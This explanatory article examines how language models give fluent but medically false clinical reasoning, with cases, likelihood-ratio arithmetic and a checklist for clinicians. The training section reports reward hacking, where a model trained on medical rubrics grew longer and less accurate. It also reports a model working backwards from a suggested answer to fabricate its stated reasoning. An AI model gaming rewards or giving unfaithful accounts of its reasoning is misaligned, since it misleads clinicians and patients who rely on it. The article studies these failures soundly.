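# Plausible but wrong clinical reasoning in large language models

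## What plausible but wrong clinical reasoning is

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Doctors, students and patients ask them clinical questions, and the models usually explain their answers, either with a short rationale or a step-by-step chain of thought. Plausible but wrong clinical reasoning is an explanation that reads like competent medicine but rests on a false or irrelevant connection between the patient's findings and a disease. The answer may still be right.

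A question from the 2015 Spanish residency examination describes a former smoker with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting obstruction of the airways) who develops clubbing, a bulbous enlargement of the fingertips, and asks for the most plausible cause. MedGemma-27B, a Google model tuned for medicine, correctly chose lung cancer. But it rejected another option, pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs), because fibrosis "is not usually associated with digital clubbing". *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) compares that reason with a physician's commentary on the same question. The physician explained that the other conditions can also cause clubbing, but not so suddenly.

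The physician is right and the model's reason is false. *Diagnosing lung involvement in inflammatory rheumatic diseases* describes clubbing as a typical sign of pulmonary fibrosis, though many other diseases share it. About half of patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the form with no known cause, have clubbing, according to *Idiopathic Clubbing Confined to Lower Limb Digits and Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The model was wrong to dismiss fibrosis on the basis of a sign this common in the disease, even if one could argue that half is not "usually".

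The answer itself was medically sound. COPD does not cause clubbing, and *What diagnostic tests should be done after discovering clubbing* (2025), a review in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, recommends a chest CT when clubbing is new, because clubbing is strongly associated with lung cancer.

### From findings to a diagnosis

Medical educators have no agreed definition of clinical reasoning, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), but its general course is familiar. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes a cycle in which a clinician takes a history, examines the patient, orders tests, and compares the results with what she knows about diseases. Sometimes one disease fits so well that she recognises it at once. More often several fit, and the list of conditions that could explain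 the findings is called the differential diagnosis.

For each disease on that list, she then asks what the history and examination should show if the patient had it, and whether they do show it. She also asks how likely each disease is given the actual findings. Further questions and tests shorten the list until one diagnosis is likely enough to act on, which can be well short of certainty.

All of this depends on symptom–condition links, which are claims that a symptom, sign or test result supports a condition, counts against it, or results from it. MedGemma's sentence about fibrosis is a false link of this kind. A reasoning step that wrongly relates or interprets clinical information in this way is called a false association.

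Links also differ in strength, which clinicians can measure. The sensitivity of a finding is the probability that a person with the condition has it. Its specificity is the probability that a person without the condition lacks it. Both terms apply to signs and symptoms as well as to laboratory tests. Together they give the likelihood ratio, which StatPearls' *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy* writes as:

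likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

A finding's likelihood ratio is how many times as often the finding occurs in people with the condition as in people without it. A ratio above 1 makes the condition more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged. The absence of the finding has its own likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

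How likely the condition ends up being also depends on its base rate, meaning how common it is among patients like this one before anyone looks at the finding. The calculation runs on odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Base-rate neglect means interpreting a finding without considering how common the disease is in patients like the one being assessed. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93%. He assumes that 80% of 80-year-old men have the cancer, so a positive result raises the probability to about 98%. For a 25-year-old, with an assumed base rate of 0.5%, the same result leaves the probability below 5%. The National Academies give the example of headache, sweating and a rapid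 heartbeat in a patient with high blood pressure. Together these are the classic picture of phaeochromocytoma, a tumour so rare that a clinician who relies on the picture alone will overestimate its likelihood.

The same arithmetic shows the error in MedGemma's explanation. *Prevalence of digital clubbing in bronchogenic carcinoma by a new digital index* (1998) reports finger measurements that indicated clubbing in 33% of patients with lung cancer and 11% of patients with COPD. With the COPD patients as the comparison group, the likelihood ratio for cancer is 3. For illustration, a doctor who had put the chance of cancer at one in ten should raise it to one in four after finding clubbing.

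Clubbing, however, does little to distinguish cancer from fibrosis. It occurs in about a third of patients with cancer and about half of patients with fibrosis, so on its own it slightly favours fibrosis. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, which may not have judged clubbing in the same way. The examination patient's smoking and COPD favour cancer by raising its base rate, and the sudden onset also favours it. The model used none of these facts in its stated reason for rejecting fibrosis.

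### Right and wrong answers, sound and unsound reasons

Reasoning is sound when its medical claims are true and support the conclusion for the patient in question. Both right and wrong answers can come with sound or unsound reasoning.

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, gave 100 board-style examination questions to DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its chain of thought before answering. The model answered 93 correctly, and a clinician on the team reviewed its reasoning on the other seven. *CURE-Med* (2026), a project on medical reasoning in several languages, reports that the most common failure among the models it tested was fluent, well-structured answers with incorrect clinical reasoning.

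| Answer | Reasoning | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Gemma-3-27B recognises end-stage diabetic kidney disease. It rejects the option that heavy protein loss in the urine is unlikely, because such loss is common at that stage. | Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues |
| Right | Unsound | MedGemma-27B picks lung cancer as the cause of new clubbing, but rejects fibrosis on the ground that it does not usually cause clubbing. | Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues |
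| Wrong | Largely sound | DeepSeek R1 recognises a limb with a blocked blood supply, suspects a clot from an irregular heartbeat and stresses urgency. It then picks surgery as the next step, where the correct next step is the anticoagulant heparin. | Moëll and colleagues |
| Wrong | Unsound | Qwen2.5-7B reads a mild viral illness as an early lung infection, although the patient has no fever and no trouble breathing. | *CURE-Med* |

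The reasoning in the limb case is only "largely sound" because its last step fails. Entirely sound reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer, as when a clinician weighs every finding correctly but the patient has the less likely disease. This should seldom happen with examination questions, since their writers aim for one defensible answer.

Even one wrong inference can lead to a wrong answer. In another of DeepSeek R1's seven errors, the patient had porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease that makes the skin blister in sunlight. The model correctly identified the disease and its usual treatments, regular removal of blood or a low dose of hydroxychloroquine. It then chose hydroxychloroquine, largely because the patient's ferritin, a measure of iron stores, was normal. But doctors try removing blood first, and it can bring remission even when iron stores are normal.

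An accuracy score cannot separate the two kinds of right answer, because it compares only the final choice with the answer key. Gemma's kidney answer and MedGemma's clubbing answer earn one point each. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) distinguishes the reasoning outcome, which is the conclusion reached, from reasoning behaviour, which is the logic that led there, and finds that most work on medical models measures the outcome. Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse, because a model loses no points for rejecting a distractor (a wrong option) for a false reason. In the Spanish study, models rejected at least one distractor for an unsound reason in 13 to 38% of their correct answers, depending on the model.

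"Right answer, wrong reason" therefore covers any correct answer with at least one unsound reason, even if the conclusion did not need that reason. For example, MedGemma's reasoning would still have supported cancer without the remark about fibrosis.

### Plausible, sound and faithful

An explanation is plausible when a reader finds it convincing. Plausibility depends a good deal on fluency, which is a poor guide to truth. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares explanations from two Qwen models of different sizes on one medical question. The explanations have the same length, form and confident tone, but they differ on one anatomical fact that determines the correct answer.

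A faithful explanation names what determined the model's answer, but a model can also generate a rationale that played no part in its choice. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) traces the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations to Jacovi and Goldberg. Neither property guarantees that the medical content is correct, so soundness is a third property.

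*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) includes a case in which a model's reason was plausible and medically sound but not faithful. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, concluded that she had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited both her facial features and her heart defect. The facial features are a convincing reason, and a medically sound one, because the syndrome does affect the face and palate. The researchers then tested each reason by ablation, which means deleting a finding from the question and asking again. When they deleted the jaw and palate findings, the answer stayed the same. When they deleted the heart defect instead, the answer changed. By this test, the heart defect drove the answer and the facial features did not, so citing the facial features was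 not faithful. Bolla and colleagues caution that ablation shows how sensitive the output is to a finding and does not reveal the model's internal mechanism.

Conversely, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give a wrong answer and faithfully report what led to it. If the normal ferritin did lead DeepSeek R1 to favour hydroxychloroquine, its explanation was faithful but unsound. This is arguably the most useful kind of mistake, because a reader who knows the treatment can see exactly where the reasoning went wrong.

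A physician can judge whether an explanation is sound by reading it, but not whether it is faithful. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) therefore score only "expressed clinical reasoning", the quality of what a response states about a given case.

### False links, invented facts and omissions

An explanation can contain no false links and still be faulty, because it rests on findings the patient never had or leaves out a finding or step that matters.

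*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes two cases that show the difference between a false link and an invented fact. In one, the patient had tick-borne encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. The model correctly noted the fever, the raised cell count in the spinal fluid, the abnormal MRI and the positive antibodies in the spinal fluid, but it falsely linked them to acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, an inflammatory condition.

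In the other case, the patient had a cavernoma, a malformed cluster of blood vessels in the brain, which had bled. The model reported cysts and a scolex, the head of a tapeworm larva, and diagnosed neurocysticercosis, a tapeworm infection of the brain. The inference was sound, because a scolex on a brain scan would be strong evidence for that diagnosis, but there was no scolex.

An omission is harder to see because every sentence in the answer may be true. In the limb case, for example, DeepSeek R1 went straight to the definitive treatment and left out the heparin that should come first. *Med-HEAL* (2026), which classifies the errors models make with hospital records, also separates omission from reasoning failure and defines it as missing documented information, such as a diagnosis or a medication.

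A reader has to check for each fault in a different way. Readers can find an invented fact by comparing the explanation with the patient's record, often without medical training. The record doesn't reveal a false link such as MedGemma's, because the patient did have clubbing and the error is about what clubbing means. To catch an omission, the reader has to know what a complete answer would contain. The rubric by Jiang and colleagues accordingly scores unsupported claims about the patient, invalid inferences and missing steps separately.

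### Why a wrong reason matters when the answer is right

MedGemma's false reason would not have harmed the ex-smoker in the examination question, because he needed investigation for lung cancer and the answer pointed to that. The same false reason could harm a different patient.

Suppose the next patient has breathlessness, widespread changes throughout both lungs on a scan, and clubbing that has developed slowly. *A 55-year-old craftsman with dyspnea and clubbing* (Scheidl, Kovacs and colleagues, 2009) explains that clubbing in this sort of diffuse lung disease primarily raises suspicion of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and that a hidden tumour becomes the concern once doctors have excluded fibrosis. A model that applied the link it gave in the examination, where the link did no harm, would treat the clubbing as evidence against fibrosis and be more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

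It is uncertain whether the model would apply it again. If the sentence about fibrosis was unfaithful, meaning that the model produced it as a rationale after making the choice, it may have no bearing on what the model does with the next patient. A clinician who has only the explanation cannot tell whether it was unfaithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* summarises work by Alaa and colleagues in which one frontier model's correct answers to examination questions only weakly predicted correct answers on real clinical cases. This gives some indirect reason for concern, because unsound reasons behind right answers would produce that pattern, though other things would too.

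A person who learns from the explanation will apply the link to later cases, whether or not the model does. Bolla and colleagues compare the problem to a medical student who memorises that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The rule will earn marks in many examinations but fail when the correct answer depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing. A student revising with MedGemma would be worse off, since the delirium rule is at least true most of the time. She would see from the answer key that the model was right to choose lung cancer, and would have good reason to believe its sentence about fibrosis as well. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues observe that students come to a teacher mainly for the explanation.

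## Why a model can explain fluently from a false link

Researchers can rarely tell where a single false sentence, such as MedGemma's remark about fibrosis and clubbing, came from. But training a model, or asking it to explain itself, could produce such sentences in four ways. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this account in experiments and inferred others from how training works.

### Learning from what people write

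Training begins with a very large body of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct next word more probable. If writers often mention clubbing near lung cancer, the model becomes more likely to mention the two together. This process never compares the text with patients.

Writers may mention two things together more or less often than they occur in the same patients, and neither frequency shows whether one causes the other. For example, doctors publish case reports about unusual patients more readily than about ordinary ones, so a rare combination of findings can be common in print.

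Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, measured the gap between how often text mentions diseases alongside demographic groups and how common the diseases are in those groups. The same problem arises with diseases and symptoms. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared close to terms for racial, ethnic and gender groups in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. White people were the racial or ethnic group mentioned most often for 87 of the 89 diseases. Only 15 of the diseases had usable national figures on how common they were in each group, and Indigenous people often ranked first in those figures.

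The researchers then took models trained only on The Pile and measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". They used these probabilities to rank the groups for each disease, then compared each ranking with the one based on real prevalence using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order, −1 when they put every pair in opposite orders, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was close to zero at every model size. The models' rankings mostly agreed better with the counts of mentions, especially for gender.

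The models' rankings still agreed only weakly with the mention counts. The racial or ethnic group a model ranked first often differed from the one mentioned most, and larger models followed the gender counts less closely than smaller ones. The counts are also rough, since a search for "white" finds white blood cells as well as white people. So the study shows that these models had not learned real prevalence, but gives only limited support to the idea that they had learned mention counts. Models trained on other text, including Llama 3 and Mistral, did no better. Across all the models and languages tested, the highest tau was 0.33, and neither further training on medical text nor training on human preferences corrected the rankings.

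Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, come closer to the question of false links. They took 12 disputed or debunked medical claims and searched three open training collections for documents that mentioned both halves of a claim close together. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted a sample of these documents into those that supported the claim, those that opposed it and those that did neither. The researchers then calculated:

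support ratio = supporting documents / (supporting + opposing documents)

| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoride in drinking water increases cancer risk | 61% | 75% | 56% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% |

Three models trained on these collections, Alpaca, OLMo and Flan-T5, all failed to deny the claims about magnets and fluoride, which had the highest support ratios. The ratio also predicted the models' answers better than the raw number of supporting documents did. Dolma holds an estimated 46,000 documents that support a link between vaccines and autism and only about 330 that support magnet therapy, but the vaccine claim has a lower support ratio because many more people have refuted it. If the same holds for symptoms, the links most at risk are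 obscure ones, such as those involving clubbing, because few people write web pages to correct mistakes about them.

This is a correlation across 12 claims in small models. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) provides a stronger test by comparing models trained on different text. Some were trained on HC4, a collection of 89 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of healthcare text, and others on text from the general web. The models trained on HC4 overprescribed opioids for patients described as American Indian or Alaska Native and underprescribed them for elderly patients, but the models trained on web text did not show this pattern. The models' architectures also affected the results.

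There is good evidence that training text shapes a model's clinical associations. But researchers are usually making an inference when they attribute a particular false link between a symptom and a disease to the two appearing together in that text.

### Asking a model for its links

Researchers can also ask a model to list symptom–condition links and check the list. Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From Knowledge Generation to Knowledge Verification*, had ChatGPT produce 5,466 disease–symptom pairs. They looked up each term in an ontology, a curated catalogue of concepts with their accepted names and synonyms. About 99% of the disease names had a match, but only 49% of the symptom names did, or 61% when synonyms were counted.

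Most of this shortfall seems to come from differences in wording. ChatGPT wrote "itchy blisters" where the ontology has "blister", and "facial redness" where it has "inflammation". Hamed and colleagues stress that an unverified term is not necessarily invalid.

The researchers checked the links separately because an ontology of symptoms lists terms but not their relations to diseases. They counted a link as verified if both terms appeared together in at least one abstract in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. They verified 62% of the disease–symptom links in abstracts from 2020 to 2024, compared with 90% of the disease–drug links.

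Even the 90% is hard to take as a measure of how many links are true. The researchers' published sample of ChatGPT's disease–drug pairs matches breast cancer with carbamazepine (an epilepsy drug), asthma with zidovudine (an HIV drug), and high cholesterol with fluoxetine (an antidepressant). All six terms are real, but none of these drugs is a standard treatment for the disease it is paired with. An abstract about depression in people with high cholesterol could still "verify" the third pair, because the method tests whether two terms are mentioned together. Such co-mentions may also be what misled the model. The method can therefore accept a false link if both terms are correctly named, and it can also reject a true link because it is phrased in lay language.

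### Why the false explanation sounds right

A model learns medical prose and links from the same text, and it can learn the prose from a page even if the page is wrong. Jia and colleagues tested how closely vocabulary follows exposure by asking models to expand abbreviations from clinical notes. Accuracy rose with the number of training documents that used the abbreviation in its clinical sense (rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.72). "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in a set of hospital discharge notes but only about 12 times with this meaning in the training corpus Dolma. Of the models tested on it, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded it correctly.

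A model can learn a word by seeing it used often enough. Learning that a link is true is much harder, because the text the model learns from must be right about the link more often than it is wrong. A model can therefore write about clubbing in good medical English while being mistaken about which diseases cause it.

The same model can reject a claim or explain it fluently, depending on the question. When Jia and colleagues asked whether there was any evidence that vaccines contain microchips, all four general-purpose models said no, but Alpaca and Flan-T5 gave technical-sounding explanations when asked "How do vaccines contain microchips?" Over all 12 claims, the share of supportive answers rose from 10% to 31% when the question took the claim for granted, and from 17% to 27% for models with extra medical training. This is probably because explanations usually follow "how" questions in ordinary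 text. A clinician who asks a model why a finding points to a certain disease is also taking the link for granted.

*CURE-Med* gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B mistook a mild viral illness for an early lung infection. Its explanation was that the absence of fever might mean the illness was not viral, and that the cough might be a sign of something more serious. This resembles good clinical reasoning because it considers a negative finding. But the absence of fever makes a lung infection less likely, so the finding counts against the model's diagnosis.

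If sound and unsound explanations are equally fluent, fluency has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader can't use it to judge whether an explanation is sound. The true ratio may be a little higher, because stronger models probably both write and reason better. But there is little reason to expect a single capable model's false explanations to read worse than its true ones. This is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

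### What graders reward

After pretraining on text, developers train a model further on the judgements of graders. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers that score well. For open-ended medical questions, developers may instead use a rubric, a written list of criteria, and have a model judge decide which criteria an answer meets. Where every criterion has a positive weight, the reward is:

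reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If a rubric for the clubbing question gave a point for discussing pulmonary fibrosis as an alternative, MedGemma's false sentence would earn it. The answer would lose no points for the falsehood unless another criterion covered the relationship between fibrosis and clubbing.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on such rewards, using about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics. A fairly accurate model judge applied the rubrics. Three stronger models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not.

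The judges who worked without the rubric also scored the answers on scales of 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model wrote longer answers with more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

The rubrics may explain this. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check that a statement is true or that something undesirable is absent. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind it satisfied fell slightly. Listing every false thing an answer might say is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow,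 Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that training cannot penalise an error that the rubric misses.

The problem was worse with a less accurate judge, GPT-4o-mini. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly marked as met early in training, and 65% by the end. Often the answer met only part of a criterion, or the judge gave credit for a claim that the answer never made. In about a sixth of the wrongly credited cases, the answer made the main claim but left out the rationale or qualification that the criterion required. Rewarding such answers weakens the training signal for learning the rationale.

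Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, and they describe the link between the rubrics' structure and the fall in quality as a correlation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result that held in every repetition. In medical consultations, training raised the answers' coverage by five points and lowered their appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. Two model judges that compared the answers without a rubric chose the untrained model's answer more often, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

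Rubric training can therefore make answers more complete but less accurate. The experiments show this in fairly small models, and the final judges were other models, not physicians. The experiments also do not separate false links from other factual errors. The same pressure may affect the most capable commercial models, but this is an inference, and their developers may use better rewards.

Some training methods also directly reward the appearance of reasoning. The method in *CURE-Med* includes a separate reward for writing numbered steps in the required format, and the program that checks the format ignores what the steps say. Another part of the reward does depend on content. On open questions, a model judge gives partial credit for reaching the right conclusion through valid reasoning.

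### Explanations that fit the answer

An explanation may also be false because the model wrote it to fit an answer it reached in another way. When a model gives its answer first, the reasons that follow depend partly on that answer, because the model generates each word from the words before it. Writing the reasons first offers some protection, but the model may still favour an answer before it has written any of them.

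The newborn with suspected DiGeorge syndrome was probably an example, since deleting the facial features the model cited did not change its diagnosis. Most of the evidence for this cause comes from experiments that delete findings, plant hints or reorder options. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also observed it in a model's internal workings. Its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that was too hard for it, along with a suggested result, and found that the model worked backwards from the suggestion to choose an intermediate figure that would produce it. This shows that the process occurs, but not how often it produces false medical reasons.

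A training example in *CURE-Med* shows how this might look in medicine. The question, in French, describes a 34-year-old woman with a history of gallstones who has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, nausea and vomiting. The answer is acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. The reasoning before it cites a fever of 38.5°C and abdominal tenderness, neither of which the question mentions.

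The invented findings supply the evidence of cholecystitis that the case lacked. Gallstones can cause pain and vomiting without inflammation, while fever and tenderness are among the findings that would point to cholecystitis. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning after the question already had a correct answer attached, so the answer probably shaped the reasons, though one example cannot prove it.

The example also matters because the *CURE-Med* project trained its models to reproduce reasoning of this kind word by word, so the next model is trained to reproduce any flaw in the data. Native speakers and reviewers with medical training had checked the dataset and given it an average rating of 4.89 out of 5.

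### Evidence that models know more than co-mention

However, medical text is full of statements about what causes what, so a model that predicts such text well has to learn something about causes, not only which words go together. Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues in which language models produced causal arguments that often beat traditional methods. They also cite Vashishtha and colleagues, who got better results by asking models to put three variables at a time in causal order.

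*Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, 2025) tested two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.2, on three levels of causal question defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association questions are about what goes with what, such as whether smokers have higher blood sugar. Intervention questions are about what would happen if someone made a change, such as quitting smoking. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if the past had been different, such as if this patient had never smoked. The researchers wrote 33 questions at each level about eight common blood tests, and four medically trained raters judged the models' answers.

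Of the 66 answers in each category, most raters accepted 45 about association, 60 about intervention and 54 about counterfactuals. A model that had learned only associations should have done best on the association questions, but these models did worst on them. However, the paper's abstract describes counterfactual questions as the hardest, and it gives o1's specificity as 0.93, while the results give 0.70. Because of these discrepancies, the finer comparisons deserve little weight.

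The questions were also easier than their labels suggest. The outcome was "decreased" for 22 of the 33 intervention questions, so a model could do well by assuming that healthier habits lower a test result. The researchers took their causal factors from MedlinePlus and the Mayo Clinic, whose pages state many of these relationships. A model can repeat a causal fact it has read without being able to work out a new one for an unusual patient. The raters also disagreed about some of the reasoning. They gave one of o1's explanations, that smoking and age raise blood sugar by impairing glucose metabolism, every rating from excellent to poor.

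Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku during a diagnosis. The model was given the case of a pregnant woman with pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. The researchers found internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the question had not named. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for other signs of the disorder, and the model's most likely replies were to ask about disturbed vision or protein in the urine.

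When the researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder disease, the model's other candidate diagnosis. This is strong evidence that the model had formed a diagnosis and used it to choose the question, much as a clinician would, because a simple association between the words in the case and the words in the reply would not explain the change.

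But a model can use an internal diagnosis and still link it incorrectly to clinical findings. If it had learned in training that fibrosis does not cause clubbing, the same process would carry that error into its answer. The experiment also does not show how often the model reasons this way, or whether its written explanations would describe this reasoning. It covered a few cases in one model, and the method reconstructs only part of the computation.

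This model and the two in the blood-test study date from 2024. Current models are far more capable and have probably learned fewer false links about common diseases. The older results show that models can learn causal relationships and reason through an unstated diagnosis, but not how reliably today's models do either with a particular patient.

### Physicians recognise patterns too

These problems may not be unique to language models. Experienced physicians also recognise many diseases at a glance from patterns they have seen before. They neglect base rates, as with phaeochromocytoma, and sometimes find reasons for a diagnosis after they have made it.

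People also write fluent explanations that rest on false links. Sim and Chen illustrate deductive reasoning with a patient who has raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision and nausea. Because a CT scan shows no bleeding or swelling, they conclude that the patient does not have a brain aneurysm. The form of the argument is fine, but an unruptured aneurysm can be present without bleeding or swelling, so such a scan does not rule one out.

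Pattern recognition is not a fault in itself, as the objection says, but physicians and models differ partly in where their patterns come from. Both learn from textbooks, but a physician also learns from patients, whom she can examine again when something does not fit. Sometimes a biopsy or the course of the illness proves her wrong. Jia and colleagues illustrate how far the two kinds of experience can differ. For 100 pieces of clinical shorthand, frequency in hospital notes had almost no correlation with frequency in web text (0.15).

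This advantage is limited, since physicians often never hear how a case turned out. Models can also learn from feedback if developers train them on real outcomes. But a model trained only on text about clubbing has no patients to check that text against, and in ordinary use its parameters do not change when a diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

A physician's fluency is imperfect but real evidence of some knowledge, because it usually takes years of supervised training to discuss lung disease with ease, and physicians learn a good deal about the disease in that time. A colleague therefore has some basis for trusting a physician who speaks like a specialist. A model learns the specialist's manner from text alone, without the supervised practice that makes it informative in a person.

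## Checking an explanation one link at a time

A clinician who cannot rely on fluency has to check the content of the explanation. With the patient's record and a good medical reference beside her, she can do this in six steps:

1. List every symptom–condition link in the explanation.
2. Check that each finding is in the patient's record.
3. Check that each medical claim is true.
4. Ask whether each finding separates the proposed condition from its rivals.
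5. Look for findings that the explanation leaves out.
6. Remove the links that failed and ask whether the conclusion still stands.

The steps apply ordinary diagnostic reasoning to a model's text and are not a validated test. They can show whether an explanation is sound, but not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

In this example, the patient and all the figures are fictional. A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two days of breathlessness. A doctor gives the notes to a model, and its output gives pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, as the most likely diagnosis, followed by this explanation: "Her breathlessness and swollen left calf are both typical of embolism, and her recent bed rest raises the risk further. We can exclude heart failure because her heart is of normal size on the X-ray."

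### Finding the links and checking the record

The explanation contains four links. It treats breathlessness, the swollen calf and bed rest as evidence for embolism, and the normal heart size as evidence against heart failure. A reader can easily miss the link about heart size because it concerns a disease the model rejected, as did MedGemma's false statement about clubbing. Readers can find links by looking for phrases such as "typical of", "consistent with" and "exclude".

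The doctor then looks for each finding in the notes. The breathlessness, the calf and the X-ray are all there, but nobody wrote anything about bed rest. The notes do mention that the patient has been keeping her leg raised, and the model may have inferred the bed rest from that.

A real model made much the same mistake in *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*. One of its tasks was to judge whether hospital patients had spent more than 72 hours in bed. One record did not mention the patient's activity, but the model inferred prolonged bed rest from notes about a raised limb and a dressing.

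Models may fill gaps like this quite often. In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, models judged whether patients qualified for reimbursement for cancer drugs, and could answer "undeterminable". Of their 235 errors, 196 were definite answers in cases that lacked the necessary information.

Sometimes the record contradicts the explanation. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* describes an error that a reviewer caught in a GPT-4 summary. The summary reported a positive HINTS examination, a check of eye movements that helps doctors detect stroke in dizzy patients, but the doctor had recorded a negative one. This is worse than a missing finding, because the true result is evidence against the explanation. When a finding is only missing from the record, as with the bed rest,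 the doctor can often ask the patient about it, and she should give it no weight until she has.

### Checking that the medical claim is true

Two of the three remaining links are true. Embolism often causes breathlessness, and the clot often comes from a leg vein, where it can make the calf swell. The third link, that a normal heart size on an X-ray rules out heart failure, is false. A heart can fail without looking enlarged, so a normal size makes heart failure only somewhat less likely.

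If the doctor is unsure about a claim, she should look it up in a source that draws on studies of patients rather than ask the model. A question like "Why does a normal heart size exclude heart failure?" assumes the claim is true, and Jia and colleagues found that models supported false medical claims more often in response to questions in that form.

A model can disagree with the reference without being wrong. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* identified 52 apparent defects in models' reasoning across 100 synthetic cases of chronic kidney disease. Of these, 33 were factual errors about drugs, such as an invented cross-reaction with sulfonamides (a family of drugs that includes some antibiotics). In the other 19, the model applied stricter limits for potassium or kidney function than the study did, which can be defensible caution.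 The researchers reclassified two DeepSeek R1 answers that had at first looked merely careful, because their caution was only apparent.

### Asking whether the finding separates the condition from its rivals

A link can be true and still add almost no support for the diagnosis. Suppose 10% of the patients this department investigates for chest complaints have an embolism, and findings occur at the rates below. The last column gives the probability of embolism if the doctor knows only that finding.

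| Finding | Patients with embolism who have it | Patients without embolism who have it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of embolism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 11% |
| Swelling of one calf | 40% | 2% | 20 | 69% |
| Fever with green sputum | 5% | 25% | 0.2 | 2% |

The probabilities are easier to follow as numbers of people. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have an embolism. Breathlessness occurs in 80 of those 100 and in 630 of the other 900, so 80 of the 710 breathless patients, or about 11%, have an embolism. A swollen calf occurs in 40 of the 100 and in only 18 of the 900, so 40 of the 58 patients with a swollen calf, or about 69%, have an embolism.

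Breathlessness therefore raises the probability by one percentage point, and the swollen calf raises it by 59 points. A reader could not tell this from the model's explanation, which calls both findings typical. The word "typical" even suggests the wrong order, because it describes how common a finding is among patients with the disease, and breathlessness, at 80%, is more common among them than a swollen calf. The swollen calf is stronger evidence because it is so rare in people without the disease.

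The model may have learned this way of writing from textbooks. According to *Conceptualization of category-oriented likelihood ratio*, traditional medical texts generally list the signs and symptoms of a disease without their predictive power. For example, they list frequent and painful urination as support for a urinary tract infection, but not how strongly each supports the diagnosis. A model trained on thousands of such lists can reproduce them accurately and still leave the reader unable to tell a strong finding from a weak one.

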